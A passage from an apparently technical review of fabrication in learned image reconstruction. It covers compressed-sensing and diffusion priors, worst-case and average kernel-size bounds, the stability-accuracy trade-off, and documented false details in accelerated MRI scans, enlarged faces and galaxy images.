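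Their experiments with celebrity faces show how much this term can matter. Each picture contained 12,288 numbers, and the generator produced pictures from a list of 100. From 500 random measurements, the method recovered recognisable faces where standard sparse methods gave blurry ones. Its results eventually stopped improving with more measurements, and above 5,000 a sparse method did better. When the generator itself had made the true image, recovery was almost perfect with very few measurements. For real faces, the average squared error per pixel was 0.028 with 500 measurements and still 0.020 with every pixel available, so most of the error came from the limits of what the generator could produce.

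In the three-unknown example, if the model set consists of objects with at most one nonzero entry, γ is about 0.62 and δ is zero. The true object (3, 3, 0) lies at a distance of 3 from the nearest member of this set. The general form of the bound multiplies this distance by 4/γ + 1, or about 7.5, so the bound on the error is 22.4. The actual error is 5.2. The bound holds, but it is more than five times the length of the object, which is 4.2. Someone who had only the two readings would not know about the distance of 3 and would calculate a bound of zero.

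Bora and colleagues also tried super-resolution, enlarging faces from 16 by 16 pixels to 64 by 64. The results resembled the originals, but the researchers warned that averaging patches of pixels may not satisfy their condition. Two faces that a generator can produce may differ mainly in details that average out within each patch. The first premise may therefore hold for super-resolution even if the generator describes faces perfectly.

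Leong and Traonmilin (2025) extended these guarantees to diffusion models in *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors*. They showed that for several kinds of model set, a denoising step with very little noise acts like moving to the nearest member of the set. The algorithm they analysed alternates such steps with corrections towards the data. It converges to the true object if the measurements are noiseless, the object belongs to the set, and A approximately preserves the differences between members.

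In *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery*, Lee, Xu and Chi (2026) studied how to recover sparse objects from noisy measurements. They focused on sparse objects because, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can sample from the posterior for every linear inverse problem. They proved that a simple diffusion-based sampler recovers these objects from close to the smallest possible number of measurements, in a running time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The result holds even if the diffusion model assumes the wrong number of nonzero entries, but it requires every nonzero entry to exceed the noise by a margin that grows slowly with the size of the object.

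Their second theorem, which has no such margin, assumes that the objects follow the prior and guarantees that the sampler's draws will closely follow the true posterior. An entry too faint for the data to determine may appear in some draws and not in others. Lee and colleagues therefore guarantee the correct distribution for faint entries, but not the correct answer as they do for strong ones.

### Does this patient belong to the model set?

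All the recovery guarantees depend on how close the object is to the model set. Measurements can sometimes show that it lies outside the set. If the two readings in the example were 3 and 1, the objects that fit would be (3 − t, 1 − t, t), and none of them has only one nonzero entry, so the software could report that the prior was wrong. With readings of 3 and 3 it has no reason to, because an object in the model set fits the data exactly. A check of the fit can detect an object outside the model set only if no object in the set would have produced the same measurements.

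Measuring x₁ directly would show which candidate is correct, since x₁ is 0 in one and 3 in the other. A hospital could likewise acquire a few more MRI lines and compare them with what the reconstruction predicts. A mismatch would reveal an error, but agreement would not rule out errors in patterns that the extra lines also miss. Ruling those out would require the full scan that acceleration was meant to avoid.

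Developers can also test the prior on complete scans of other people. If the model set describes the scans of 300 people well, without exception, developers can be about 95% confident that exceptions are rarer than 1 in 100 among similar patients. But if an abnormality affects 1 person in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 has it. The test therefore supports the prior for typical patients but provides very little evidence about patients with this abnormality.

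Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling*, proved a guarantee for any prior distribution, even one that gives every image some probability. The number of random measurements a posterior sampler needs depends on how many balls of a given radius would cover nearly all of the prior's probability. It is proportional to the logarithm of that count, and no method can succeed with far fewer. In one version of the guarantee, the balls may leave out 1% of the probability, and the reconstruction is accurate with 97% probability. The 97% is an average over objects as well as over noise and measurements, so a sampler could satisfy the guarantee and still fail for every patient with a 1-in-1,000 abnormality.

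The theorem also holds when the prior is slightly wrong. The prior's error is the average distance its probability must be moved to match the true distribution, and it can be as large as the noise. Suppose the training set contains no one with the rare abnormality, so the prior has a healthy version in place of each such patient. If the two versions are a distance D apart and one patient in 1,000 has the abnormality, the average distance is D/1,000. The prior then meets the condition unless D is more than 1,000 times the size of the noise. Jalal and colleagues' guarantee can therefore hold even when the prior gives the abnormality zero probability.

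A trained network may respond badly to features absent from its training data. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) tested a network trained to reconstruct pictures of ellipses from simulated X-ray measurements. When they added a bird and a logo to one picture, the network washed out the new detail completely and distorted the ellipse directly above it, even though it had been trained on ellipses. Gottschling and colleagues point out that the null space and restricted isometry conditions constrain what a method can recover near the null space, while ordinary training does not.

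Burns and Fridovich-Keil name tumours as a central difficulty for posterior samplers because tumours are improbable but very important. A sparsity prior has an advantage here because a small bright spot adds only a few nonzero entries wherever it appears, so the model set can include it even if nobody has seen one there before. Learned priors fit typical images more closely, which let Bora and colleagues use five to ten times fewer measurements than a sparse method. However, this closer fit can also exclude images of unusual patients.

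Developers could widen a learned model set by adding diseased versions of the healthy images. Each brain would then belong to the set both with and without the lesion, and the difference between the two versions is the lesion itself. Bora and colleagues' condition, apart from its small allowance, would require

‖A(lesion)‖ ≥ γ‖lesion‖

so the scanner would have to register the lesion with reasonable strength. A dot one pixel wide contributes equally to every spatial frequency, so an MRI scan that keeps a quarter of the frequencies registers a quarter of the dot's energy, which may be enough if the noise is low. If a lesion's pattern lies mostly in the frequencies that the scan skipped, widening the model set only makes the ambiguity explicit, and recovering the lesion reliably would take more measurements.

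## Limits that hold for every reconstruction method

The argument for inevitable fabrication compared two brains that produce identical measurements. In practice, a scanner often registers a lesion faintly, so the measurements differ slightly, and software could in principle use that difference to tell the brains apart. *The troublesome kernel*, by Gottschling and colleagues, analyzes the consequences of relying on such small differences. ("Kernel" is another word for null space.) The final version appeared in *SIAM Review* in 2025. Most of its theorems apply to hand-written formulas as well as neural networks, because the proofs use only a method's errors and how much its output changes when the measurements change.

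### Accuracy against stability

Suppose the two-pixel instrument gains a very weak extra channel. Besides the sum of the pixels, it now records a thousandth of their difference, so the forward operator is

A = [[1, 1], [0.001, −0.001]]

The object (10, 0) gives the readings (10, 0.01), and (0, 10) gives (10, −0.01). This A has no null space, so without noise the readings determine the object exactly. But the two objects are 14.1 apart, while their readings are only 0.02 apart. Software that reconstructs both correctly must change its answer by 14.1 when the readings change by 0.02, an amplification of 707. Noise of 0.02 in the weak second channel can turn one answer into the other.

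The largest amplification that a method ever applies is its Lipschitz constant, L. A method with a small L is stable, since small changes in the measurements cause only small changes in the output. For any two objects x and x′, the noiseless outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the measurements, and it follows that

error on x + error on x′ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − L‖A(x − x′)‖

If L is 10, the two errors in the example must add up to at least 13.9. The method can put nearly all of this error on one object, or divide it equally by returning a result close to (5, 5) in both cases. The total can fall below 13.9 only if L is larger.

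Gottschling and colleagues proved that stability can make a method fabricate a detail in one object if the method reconstructs another object accurately. Let x be an object without a certain detail d, and suppose that the measurements of the detail, Ad, have size at most δ. If the method reconstructs x + d to within δ, then its output for x lies within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d, for any noise of size up to δ in the measurements of x. This is because the noisy measurements of x are at most 2δ away from those of x + d, so the two outputs differ by at most 2Lδ, and the output for x + d is off by at most δ. In the example, with δ = 0.02 and L = 10, a method that gets (10, 0) right must give an output within 0.42 of (10, 0) when the object is (0, 10).

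They demonstrated this with a network that reconstructed brain images from 20% of their frequencies. They trained it to recover a brain image containing two added details, a drawing of Mickey Mouse, which lay in the null space, and a thumb, which produced strong measurements. When they gave the network measurements of the plain brain, its reconstruction contained Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. A network for CT with 50 viewing angles transferred the word "SIAM" in the same way. Because the researchers designed the details to be nearly invisible and trained each network on the image that contained them, the demonstrations show how transfer works but not how common it is. In real scans, the null space has plenty of room for such details. It has 49,152 dimensions for an MRI image of 256 by 256 pixels scanned at a quarter of its frequencies.

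A method that reconstructs both objects well avoids this kind of transfer but becomes unstable. Suppose a continuous method reconstructs x and x′ to within η each, and their measurements differ by at most η. Then, close to the measurements of x, the method amplifies some small change by at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

which is 705 in the example if η is 0.02. Some disturbance of size at most η also makes the method return an image within η of x′ when the true object is x. The false detail is therefore still possible, but it now takes noise in a particular direction to produce it.

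Developers can choose a point along this trade-off. Gottschling and colleagues trained three networks on the same images with about 17% of the frequencies, using clean, slightly noisy or very noisy measurements. Networks trained on noisier measurements were more stable against worst-case noise but less accurate. The trade-off can also arise without a null space. In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analyse it for neural networks in problems that have enough measurements but amplify noise.

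The abstract of *The troublesome kernel* describes instabilities and hallucinations as "not rare events", which is stronger than what its theorems establish. If the noise can take any value, the theorems guarantee a nonzero probability that it produces the false detail, but this probability could be one in a billion. They also show that Gaussian noise with a small nonzero mean can make the failure nearly certain, but the mean has to be chosen to cause the failure, and the main theorem doesn't specify how small the variance must be. The experiments add some evidence about ordinary noise, since zero-mean Gaussian noise caused DeepMRI-net, a network for accelerated MRI, to remove a feature from an image reconstructed from 33% of its frequencies.

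Another theorem concerns stable methods that perform well on a finite set of images, such as a training set. Given such a method and a nearly invisible detail, there are infinitely many model sets that contain these images and for which the method gets the detail wrong on all the other images in the set. Gottschling and colleagues construct these model sets for the proof by adding altered copies of one of the images, with changes that the instrument hardly registers. Since the finite set can include the test images too, excellent test scores cannot rule out fabrication, but the theorem gives no reason to think that images of real patients form such a model set.

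The same theorem provides an algorithm that correctly reconstructs every member of the constructed model set. But the algorithm must be given the set in advance, and it identifies the object from a tiny difference in noiseless measurements. Noise in a real scanner could hide this difference.

### Kernel size

A simpler limit does not involve stability at all. For a given measurement, the diameter of the feasible set is the distance between its two most distant members. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter that any measurement can produce:

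kernel size = largest ‖x − x′‖ over all possible objects x and x′ that can give the same measurement

The noise may differ between the two objects, so x with one possible noise value and x′ with another may give the same measurement.

Suppose x and x′ can both give the measurement y, and a method answers z. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to x′. These last two distances are the errors the method would make on the two objects, so at least one of them is ‖x − x′‖/2 or more. Applying this to the most distant pair gives

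worst-case error ≥ kernel size / 2

This holds for every method that returns a single answer, however its designers built it and however much computing power it uses.

In the original two-pixel example, where only the sum is measured, the possible objects for a reading of 10 are (10, 0) and (0, 10). The diameter of this set is √200, or 14.1, so no method can have a worst-case error below half of that, 7.07. The midpoint (5, 5) achieves this minimum because it is 7.07 from both objects. The posterior mean (9, 1) has the smallest expected squared error, but it is 1.4 from the common object (10, 0) and 12.7 from the rare one (0, 10). Software that must return one of the possible objects has a worst-case error of 14.1, twice the minimum.

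Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023), in *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*, proved the bound for very general instruments and measures of distance, and for methods that return several answers. They also proved that the smallest achievable worst-case error is never more than the whole kernel size. The best method returns a centre of the feasible set, a point whose greatest distance from any member of the set is as small as possible. Earlier research on optimal recovery had found similar bounds under other names.

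Even the centre does not always reach the lower bound. Suppose an instrument measures the sum of three pixels, the reading is 10, and the possible objects are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Any two of them are 14.1 apart, so the lower bound, half the diameter, is again 7.07. But the centre, with 3.33 in each pixel, is 8.16 from all three objects, and every other point is farther than that from at least one of them.

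Ordinary training does not direct a network towards this centre. The training examples for the two-pixel instrument pair a reading of 10 with (10, 0) or (0, 10), never with (5, 5). A network that fits either kind of example closely cannot have the smallest worst-case error. *The troublesome kernel* gives a general version of this result, in which stable methods with small training errors are not optimal for certain model sets.

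Kernel size also applies to problems without a null space. In denoising, if the noise is always smaller than ε, two pictures almost 2ε apart can produce the same noisy picture, so the kernel size can be close to 2ε. Under the conditions that compressed sensing requires, the kernel size is at most a constant times the size of the noise, so it is zero when there is no noise.

The kernel size is informative only if the noise is bounded. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so any object could in principle produce any measurement, and every feasible set would include the whole model set. The bound would still be true, but the worst case might depend on a noise value that never occurs in practice. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off for the noise, and a higher cut-off gives a larger diameter.

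### When a realistic answer must be false

A reconstruction can have a large error without being a fabrication, since an average such as (5, 5) contains no realistic false detail. Iagaru and colleagues therefore added a realism requirement in a theorem they summarise as "Transfer of Small Details is Inevitable".

The theorem applies to a bounded model set and a continuous forward operator, which need not be linear. The noise is added to the measurements and is always smaller than a fixed size ε. Take a measurement y whose feasible set has a diameter D greater than zero, and choose any threshold η greater than zero but less than D/2. The method may return one image or several, but all its outputs must belong to the model set. It must also meet at least one of two conditions:

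- It is very stable. One of its outputs for y lies within η of everything it returns for y and for any other possible measurement less than ε away from y.
- It is data-consistent, and its outputs for y all lie within η of one another.

Then the method transfers a false detail at the threshold η for at least one object in the feasible set and at least one possible noise value.

The argument is similar to that for the error bound. Let z be one of the outputs for y, close to all the others. If every member of the feasible set were within η of z, no two members could be more than 2η apart. But D is greater than 2η, so some possible object x lies more than η from z. When x is the true object and the noise produces the measurement y, the method returns z, which is realistic and false. In the two-pixel example, η can be anything below 7.07, and software that always returns (10, 0) transfers the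 detail (10, −10) onto the object (0, 10).

This argument and the theorem's guarantee cover only one noise value. The argument doesn't assume that reconstructions are consistent with the data, so it also applies to a method that ignores the data and always returns the same realistic image.

Data consistency limits how large false details can be. A realistic output that fits the data belongs to the feasible set, so it cannot be further than D from the true object. Iagaru and colleagues proved that data-consistent methods with realistic outputs never transfer a detail larger than the kernel size, and that a transferred detail changes the measurements by at most 2ε. A consistency check therefore limits fabrication to details that the instrument cannot reliably distinguish from noise.

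A method can avoid the theorem by returning an average outside the model set, such as (5, 5) or (9, 1), or by returning a wide set of answers. For example, software that shows both (10, 0) and (0, 10) has outputs 14.1 apart, which is too far to meet either condition for any permitted η.

How well a posterior sampler protects a user depends on how many draws the user sees. The draws may vary widely, but a user who looks at only one sees none of that variation. Iagaru and colleagues met this problem with a diffusion model that enlarges satellite pictures. They generated 11 reconstructions of one scene and had to discard four before the rest were similar enough for their test of detail transfer. They note that keeping only one would have removed the variation completely.

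To prevent a fabrication of a given size while still returning one realistic image, developers have to make the feasible sets smaller by taking more measurements, reducing the noise, or justifying a narrower model set. Making the network more or less stable does not help. An unstable method still meets the second condition if it returns one realistic, data-consistent image. Developers often add noise during training to make the network more stable, but Iagaru and colleagues point out that a method stable enough to meet the first condition will transfer details.

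The theorem proves that the method reconstructs at least one possible object incorrectly, but not that it does so often. If 999 in 1,000 objects were (10, 0), D would still be 14.1 and the theorem would still apply.

### Digits, brain scans and satellite pictures

Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits. They shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained three copies of the same network to enlarge them again. One copy was trained on small images without noise, one on images with a noise level of 0.3, and one on images with a noise level of 0.6. This noise was negligible compared with the overall magnitude of the images, but similar to the distance between the closest small images, which were 0.2 to 0.4 apart.

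The training data omitted the digits 1, 3 and 4 to imitate a training set that lacks some of the objects it should represent. Inspection by eye of the first 100 test reconstructions showed that the network trained without noise fabricated nothing and accurately reconstructed even the digits it had never seen. The kernel size computed from the full training collection was zero, because no two images shrank to exactly the same small image. The network trained at a noise level of 0.3 fabricated some digits, and at 0.6 the fabrications were more frequent and more severe. All the reconstructions from the two networks trained with noise were data-consistent, so checking them against the small images would not have caught the false ones.

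All three networks lacked the same digits, so the missing training data alone cannot explain the difference between them. But networks that had seen all ten digits might have fabricated less at the same noise levels, so some of these errors may have been avoidable. The perfect result without noise does not rule out occasional fabrication, because a method that fabricated in 3% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 images without a failure.

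The digits also show why detail transfer needs a sensible threshold. In one case a 4 became a 9, which counted as detail transfer for any threshold between 0.70 and 0.90, measured as the average brightness difference per pixel where the two digits differed. A correctly reconstructed 7 also met the definition, but only for thresholds between 0.17 and 0.37. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore count only the incorrect reconstruction as a transfer, while 0.3 would count only the correct one.

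For MRI, they took more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, combined the data from several coils into single-coil images, and simulated eightfold acceleration with 22 complete lines at the centre of k-space. They then looked for pairs of real slices with almost the same measurements. Even for the closest pairs, a U-Net's reconstructions showed details that belonged to one slice and not the other, so the slices could still be told apart from their measurements. They therefore found no usable feasible sets. This is weak evidence that brain scans are unambiguous, because each image has 102,400 pixels and 16,500 examples cannot include every small variation in anatomy.

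The researchers therefore constructed their own pairs. They took a detail from one slice, kept only its null-space part, and blended it into another slice. The altered slice had nearly the same measurements as the original. If the altered slice looks like a possible brain, the earlier argument about two brains applies to the pair.

Researchers added blood vessels to one brain-scan slice, removed them from another, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) in a third, and added a pineal cyst to a fourth. All four altered slices looked realistic, but the U-Net's reconstructions hardly changed. If the patient really had the cyst, the U-Net's reconstruction would leave it out.

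A mass from another scan gave a different result. Much of its pattern lay in frequencies that the accelerated scan had recorded, so its null-space part looked very different from the original mass. A real mass of this kind would leave a trace in the data, so a data-consistent method could not invent or erase it in its original form. The U-Net did not show the null-space part that Iagaru and colleagues had pasted in, but they could not say whether that part looked realistic.

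These are hand-picked examples from a simulated single-coil scan, and the cyst might not vanish in a clinical scan with several coils. The contrast between the cyst and the mass suggests that an abnormality's medical importance doesn't determine whether the scanner can detect it. A doctor can't tell from the acceleration factor alone which abnormalities will still appear in the image.

To test the error bound on more cases, they replaced the ventricle in 2,000 slices and kept the 1,686 pairs that met their criteria for similarity and data consistency. For each pair, they compared the larger of the U-Net's two errors with the distance between the original and altered ventricles. The error was rarely as low as the minimum, which is half this distance, but it was of the same order of magnitude. To reach the minimum, the U-Net would have had to produce an average of the two ventricles. It usually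 produced something that matched neither, and its error could exceed the full distance between them.

The satellite pictures came from Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation mission, and a diffusion model enlarged them fourfold, from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. The researchers again altered pictures using only the null-space part of a change. In one picture, they could make undamaged buildings look damaged and the result remained realistic, so no method could determine the buildings' condition from the small picture alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses from another picture, the houses only became blurred, because the small picture contained enough information about them that any data-consistent method would show something similar there.

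Iagaru and colleagues had only 179 pairs of large and small satellite pictures, too few to find two whole pictures that matched. They cut the pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gave them more than 160,000 examples and let them search for feasible sets automatically. In a comparison of 1,000 random patches, the diffusion model's worst-case error was often close to half the computed diameter of the feasible set. They concluded that the model's outputs were near the centre of the feasible set and that it was, in effect, "abstaining from producing sharp images". The model therefore reduced its worst-case error by producing images less realistic than the theorem assumes.

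### What a finite dataset leaves out

All these diameters are computed from a limited number of examples, while the theorems cover every possible object. Iagaru and colleagues proved that the computed diameter is still a lower bound on the true one, because adding an object to the model set can only add members to a feasible set. They also proved that it approaches the true diameter as random examples accumulate, provided that the sampling can reach every part of the model set.

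The objection therefore weakens claims of safety more than claims of danger. Half the computed diameter is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, because the two objects that produced it are both possible, but the full diameter is not a valid upper bound, because the data may lack a more distant object. This is consistent with the MRI and satellite experiments, where some errors exceeded the computed diameter. The kernel size of zero for noiseless digits shows only that the collection contained no ambiguous pair. Shrinking 784 pixels to 144 leaves a null space of at least 640 dimensions, so two different digits outside the collection could still produce the same small image.

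Computed diameters can also be too large if the researchers count objects that are not possible. A pasted cyst may look convincing even if that exact anatomy never occurs. In the satellite experiment, one of the patches that fitted the data showed farmland in the middle of a forest, which Iagaru and colleagues considered unlikely but physically possible. Assuming too high a noise level can also make the diameter too large, because it admits objects that do not fit the real measurement. For the MRI scans, the researchers did not know the appropriate noise level. The reliability of the lower bound therefore depends on how well they judge what could have been in the scanner and how noisy the scanner is.

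*Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) replaces the largest distance between objects that fit the same measurement with an average distance. It proves that the average error of any method on the dataset used is at least half this average. The bound holds exactly for a finite dataset, however its examples were chosen, but extending it to new objects requires random samples from the same population. To calculate the bound, researchers need to find or generate several objects for each measurement. They can then estimate the best achievable accuracy before they train a network. If existing methods already come close to it, a better network will not help much.

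In the two-pixel example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two independent draws from the posterior differ with probability 0.18, and when they differ, their squared distance is 200. The mean squared distance is therefore 36, and its square root, 6, is the average kernel size. No method can have a root-mean-square error below half the average kernel size, which is 3 here. The lowest possible error in this example is 4.2, which the posterior mean achieves. If the probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001, the average kernel size would fall to 0.63, but the worst-case kernel size would remain 14.1.

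## Avoidable and unavoidable fabrication in practice

A method that returns one realistic image from ambiguous data will sometimes fabricate, but any particular false detail may still have been avoidable. The false details found in real scans and photographs have three possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

- Contradictions are details that the measurements rule out. The software had the information it needed and failed to use it, and a consistency check can catch the mistake.
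- Prior errors fit the measurements, but the prior describes the wrong objects or the software applies it badly. Better training or better software can reduce them.
- Undetermined details remain open even when the prior is correct. Only new measurements can settle them.

In the two-pixel example, the answer (8, 0) contradicts a reading of 10. The nearest answer that fits is (9, 1). This correction removes the contradiction, but if the object is (0, 10), the bright pixel is still on the wrong side.

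Now suppose the developers trained the software on objects from another hospital, where nine in ten are bright on the right. It outputs (0, 10) for every reading of 10. Among 100 local objects, 90 are bright on the left, so it is wrong 90 times. Retraining on local objects changes the output to (10, 0), which is wrong for only 10 objects, all of which the software got right before. Researchers can say that the poor prior raised the number of errors from 10 to 90, but they can't always assign a cause to a single false image.

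### Telling the causes apart

To find contradictions, researchers need the raw measurements, the forward operator and an estimate of the noise. Even with all three, they can miss a small false detail if they check only the total misfit. Suppose a scan has a million measurements, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and the reconstruction is perfect except for one false lesion. Noise alone contributes about a million to the total squared misfit, and that amount varies by about 1,400 from scan to scan. A lesion that adds 1,000 to the total would go unnoticed.

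A targeted check is much more sensitive. If a doctor doubts that the lesion is real, the software can erase it and compare how well the two versions fit the data. The version without the lesion fits better by about 1,000, and noise changes this difference by only about 63. If the two versions had fitted equally well, the data could not have determined whether the lesion existed. Iagaru and colleagues propose a similar way for practitioners to examine individual details by hand, which requires a known linear forward operator and a realistic-looking alternative version.

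Developers can also prevent contradictions with the measured data by using a network that edits only the null-space part of an image. Granstedt and colleagues point out that such a network can't remove noise from the measured part, so that requires another step. Some networks instead allow small departures from the data, but the FDA researchers consider it unknown whether this tradeoff is worthwhile in many medical uses.

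Prior errors show up when researchers change the patients but keep the measurement the same. In the hallucination-map experiment, for example, researchers applied a network trained on adults to children's scans. Researchers can expose undetermined details by changing the measurement while keeping the gaps in the training data the same, as in the experiment with handwritten digits. Pasted-detail experiments also identify these details, because they produce two realistic images with almost the same measurements.

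### Accelerated MRI

The 2020 fastMRI challenge provided the kind of data that can separate all three causes. The organisers had complete raw scans from hospital scanners and gave entrants only some of the lines of data in each. Comparing an entry with the complete scan showed which details were false. Iagaru and colleagues recall that hallucinations appeared even among the highest-ranked entries. With such data, researchers can check a false detail against the lines the entrants received, retrain the network on other patients, and restore the missing lines until the error disappears.

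Evidence from commercial products is harder to interpret. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) lists hallucinations among the potential artifacts of the tools on sale. One such tool, Siemens Healthineers' Deep Resolve Boost, applies neural networks repeatedly to a scanner's raw data. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared it with standard scans in neuroradiology, and Iagaru and colleagues quote their results as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare.

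Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences (series of images taken with particular scanner settings) and at least as good as in the standard scan in 95.7%. But 84.8% contained new artifacts, commonly in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also harder to make out. If these percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 79% had both a new artifact and a rating of good or fair.

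The figure of 84.8% counts new artifacts of every kind, so it is not a fabrication rate. The quoted results include no separate number for realistic false anatomy. Many new artifacts in accelerated scans look nothing like anatomy. *Feasibility of deep learning-accelerated ultrafast T1-weighted VIBE Dixon imaging of the pelvis*, a study of scans for prostate cancer, associates AI reconstruction with aliasing and with parallel stripes where the signal is weak. The stripes do not count as fabrications if a radiologist can recognise them. The study also describes a slightly artificial or plastic look.

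Hakim and colleagues did find realistic false signals in two patients. The accelerated images looked slightly better overall and less noisy than the standard ones, but they contained new abnormalities in the temporal lobes that a doctor could have mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that neither patient had a lesion there. These cases show that this kind of fabrication happens with a commercial product, but we can't tell from them how often it happens.

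*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a third case, from a hospital in Bern. A 30-year-old man with pain in his right hip had the joint scanned once conventionally and once with acceleration and Deep Resolve Boost, which cut the time from 3:03 to 2:03 minutes. The conventional images showed an intact joint, but the accelerated ones showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect on the head of the femur. The false damage appeared in at least 11 consecutive images, so checking the next slice would not have exposed it.

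The two scans differed in several ways besides the software. The accelerated scan skipped more lines and recorded each remaining line once instead of twice. Its acquired pixels measured 0.24 by 0.27 mm, against 0.44 by 0.63 mm in the conventional scan, so each covered less than a quarter of the area and produced a weaker signal. Bosbach and colleagues treated the conventional scan as the truth, although its larger pixels could in principle miss fine damage.

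Their comparison also can't show what caused the false damage. If the damage contradicted the accelerated measurements, Siemens could have prevented it with a stricter consistency step. The network might have been trained on too few healthy young hips, which would point to an error in its prior. Or the weaker signal might have left the cartilage surface undetermined. To tell which, researchers would have to reconstruct the same accelerated data without the network and test both versions of the joint against those data. They would also need to know what the network was trained on, and Bosbach and colleagues ask for access to that data.

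Ratings of image quality can't replace such tests. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, by Lyo and colleagues, covered 26 patients and 113 pairs of conventional and accelerated sequences. Four neuroradiologists rated them on a five-point scale without knowing which was which. The average scores were slightly above neutral, at 3.5 to 3.6, but agreement between the readers was poor, with coefficients of 0.06 to 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lyo and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of image were functionally equivalent. But poor agreement makes a real difference harder to detect, so the result only weakly supports equivalence. Readers who rate sharpness, noise and the clarity of structures may also give a high score to a structure that does not exist.

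### Enlarged faces and noisy galaxies

In 2020, PULSE, a Duke University program that enlarges small pictures of faces, turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. PULSE searches the faces a generator can produce for one that matches the small picture when shrunk, so a consistency check would not have caught this error. The wrong complexion was largely a prior error, and a generator trained on a wider range of faces would probably have come closer. But no training could have made the result a reliable likeness, because a few hundred pixels fit the faces of many different people and leave the exact features undetermined.

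The false bowel loops that Granstedt and colleagues found in an enlarged CT image are harder to classify as avoidable or unavoidable. A loop of bowel is usually a few centimetres wide, and the pixels of a CT image shrunk fourfold are only about 3 mm wide, so a whole extra loop drawn over other tissue should not have matched the small image. But if the software had divided one loop in two by drawing a thin wall, the result might still have matched. Researchers could check by shrinking the output and comparing it with the input.

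Astronomers have a similar problem when they sharpen pictures of galaxies, because the telescope blurs fine detail and noise covers faint objects. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) tested several networks on pictures from CANDELS, a survey of distant galaxies. One network, a U-Net, produced plausible features that were absent from the true images. An earlier measure designed for galaxies counts a detected object as a hallucination if its centre is more than five pixels from the centre of any true object. Li and colleagues note that this measure ignores errors in an object's shape or texture.

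Noise makes consistency checks much less useful. In the denoising example, with a dot 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings and a noise level of 25, reconstructions with and without the dot fit the noisy picture almost equally well. Averaging 100 exposures would reduce the noise to 2.5 levels, and the dot would then be four standard deviations brighter than its surroundings. An astronomer may be able to collect that much more light, but a CT scan would need a hundred times as much radiation, and doctors try to keep the dose as low as they reasonably can.

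### Measuring fabrication

To compare methods, researchers need to know how much each one fabricates, but they have no reliable way to measure this. For *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) had two experts mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues treat 0.60 as the minimum for reliable labels.

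The standard image scores have a different fault, which is that a slight blur everywhere can worsen them more than a small false lesion does. Kim and colleagues compared hallucinated images with slightly blurred but correct ones, using brain scans and photographs of industrial products. In their examples, the hallucinated images scored better on peak signal-to-noise ratio, SSIM and LPIPS, which compares images through the features a neural network computes.

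HalluGen creates false details deliberately, so their positions are known without labelling. While a diffusion model reconstructs a brain image, the program selects patches 16 to 24 pixels wide that contain visible structure. To produce a false detail that contradicts the measurements, it reverses the usual correction inside those patches, so that each step moves the image away from the measurements. To produce one that fits the measurements, it keeps the correction but also pushes the patch away from the true image, both in pixel values and in the features computed by a second network. The program reduces the push in the last steps so that the diffusion model can make the result look natural. A final test rejects any image whose false details are too weak or of the wrong kind.

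Kim and colleagues applied this to 1,450 brain slices, degraded to imitate scans from a cheaper machine with a weak magnet. For each slice they produced an ordinary reconstruction, one with details that contradicted the data, and one with false details that fit the data. They measured the mean squared error inside the altered patches.

| Reconstruction | Misfit to the measurements | Error against the true image |
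|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| With contradictions | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| With false details that fit the data | 0.003 | 0.041 |

A consistency check would easily catch the contradictions, whose misfit to the measurements is more than six times that of the ordinary reconstruction. The check would be misleading for the other false details, which fit the measurements better than the ordinary reconstruction does but have almost twice its error against the true image. Software that generated several images and kept the best-fitting one could therefore select a false image.

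Two experts who saw the altered images mixed with ordinary reconstructions identified them with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing. But the alterations were substantial. In the altered patches, the overlap between brain tissues in the reconstruction and in the true image fell from 0.86 to about 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match.

With these images, Kim and colleagues developed a score called SHAFE, which compares an image with the truth patch by patch and gives more weight to patches likely to contain a false detail. SHAFE raised the area under the detection curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector) by 0.25 and reduced the share of missed hallucinations by 24 percentage points. But HalluGen creates false details by deliberately pushing images away from the truth, and those from ordinary software may have different shapes and sizes. HalluGen also sorts false details into only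 two classes, those that contradict the data and those that fit it. The second class mixes prior errors with undetermined details, so researchers can't use the dataset to tell how much better training would help.

Kim and colleagues also trained detectors that work without the true image, and these could recognise some failures of real restoration software. But a detector must give the same result for the two brains with identical measurements, even though the software's output is false for only one of them. At best, a detector can learn how often such outputs are false, and for that it needs training examples that resemble the hospital's patients.

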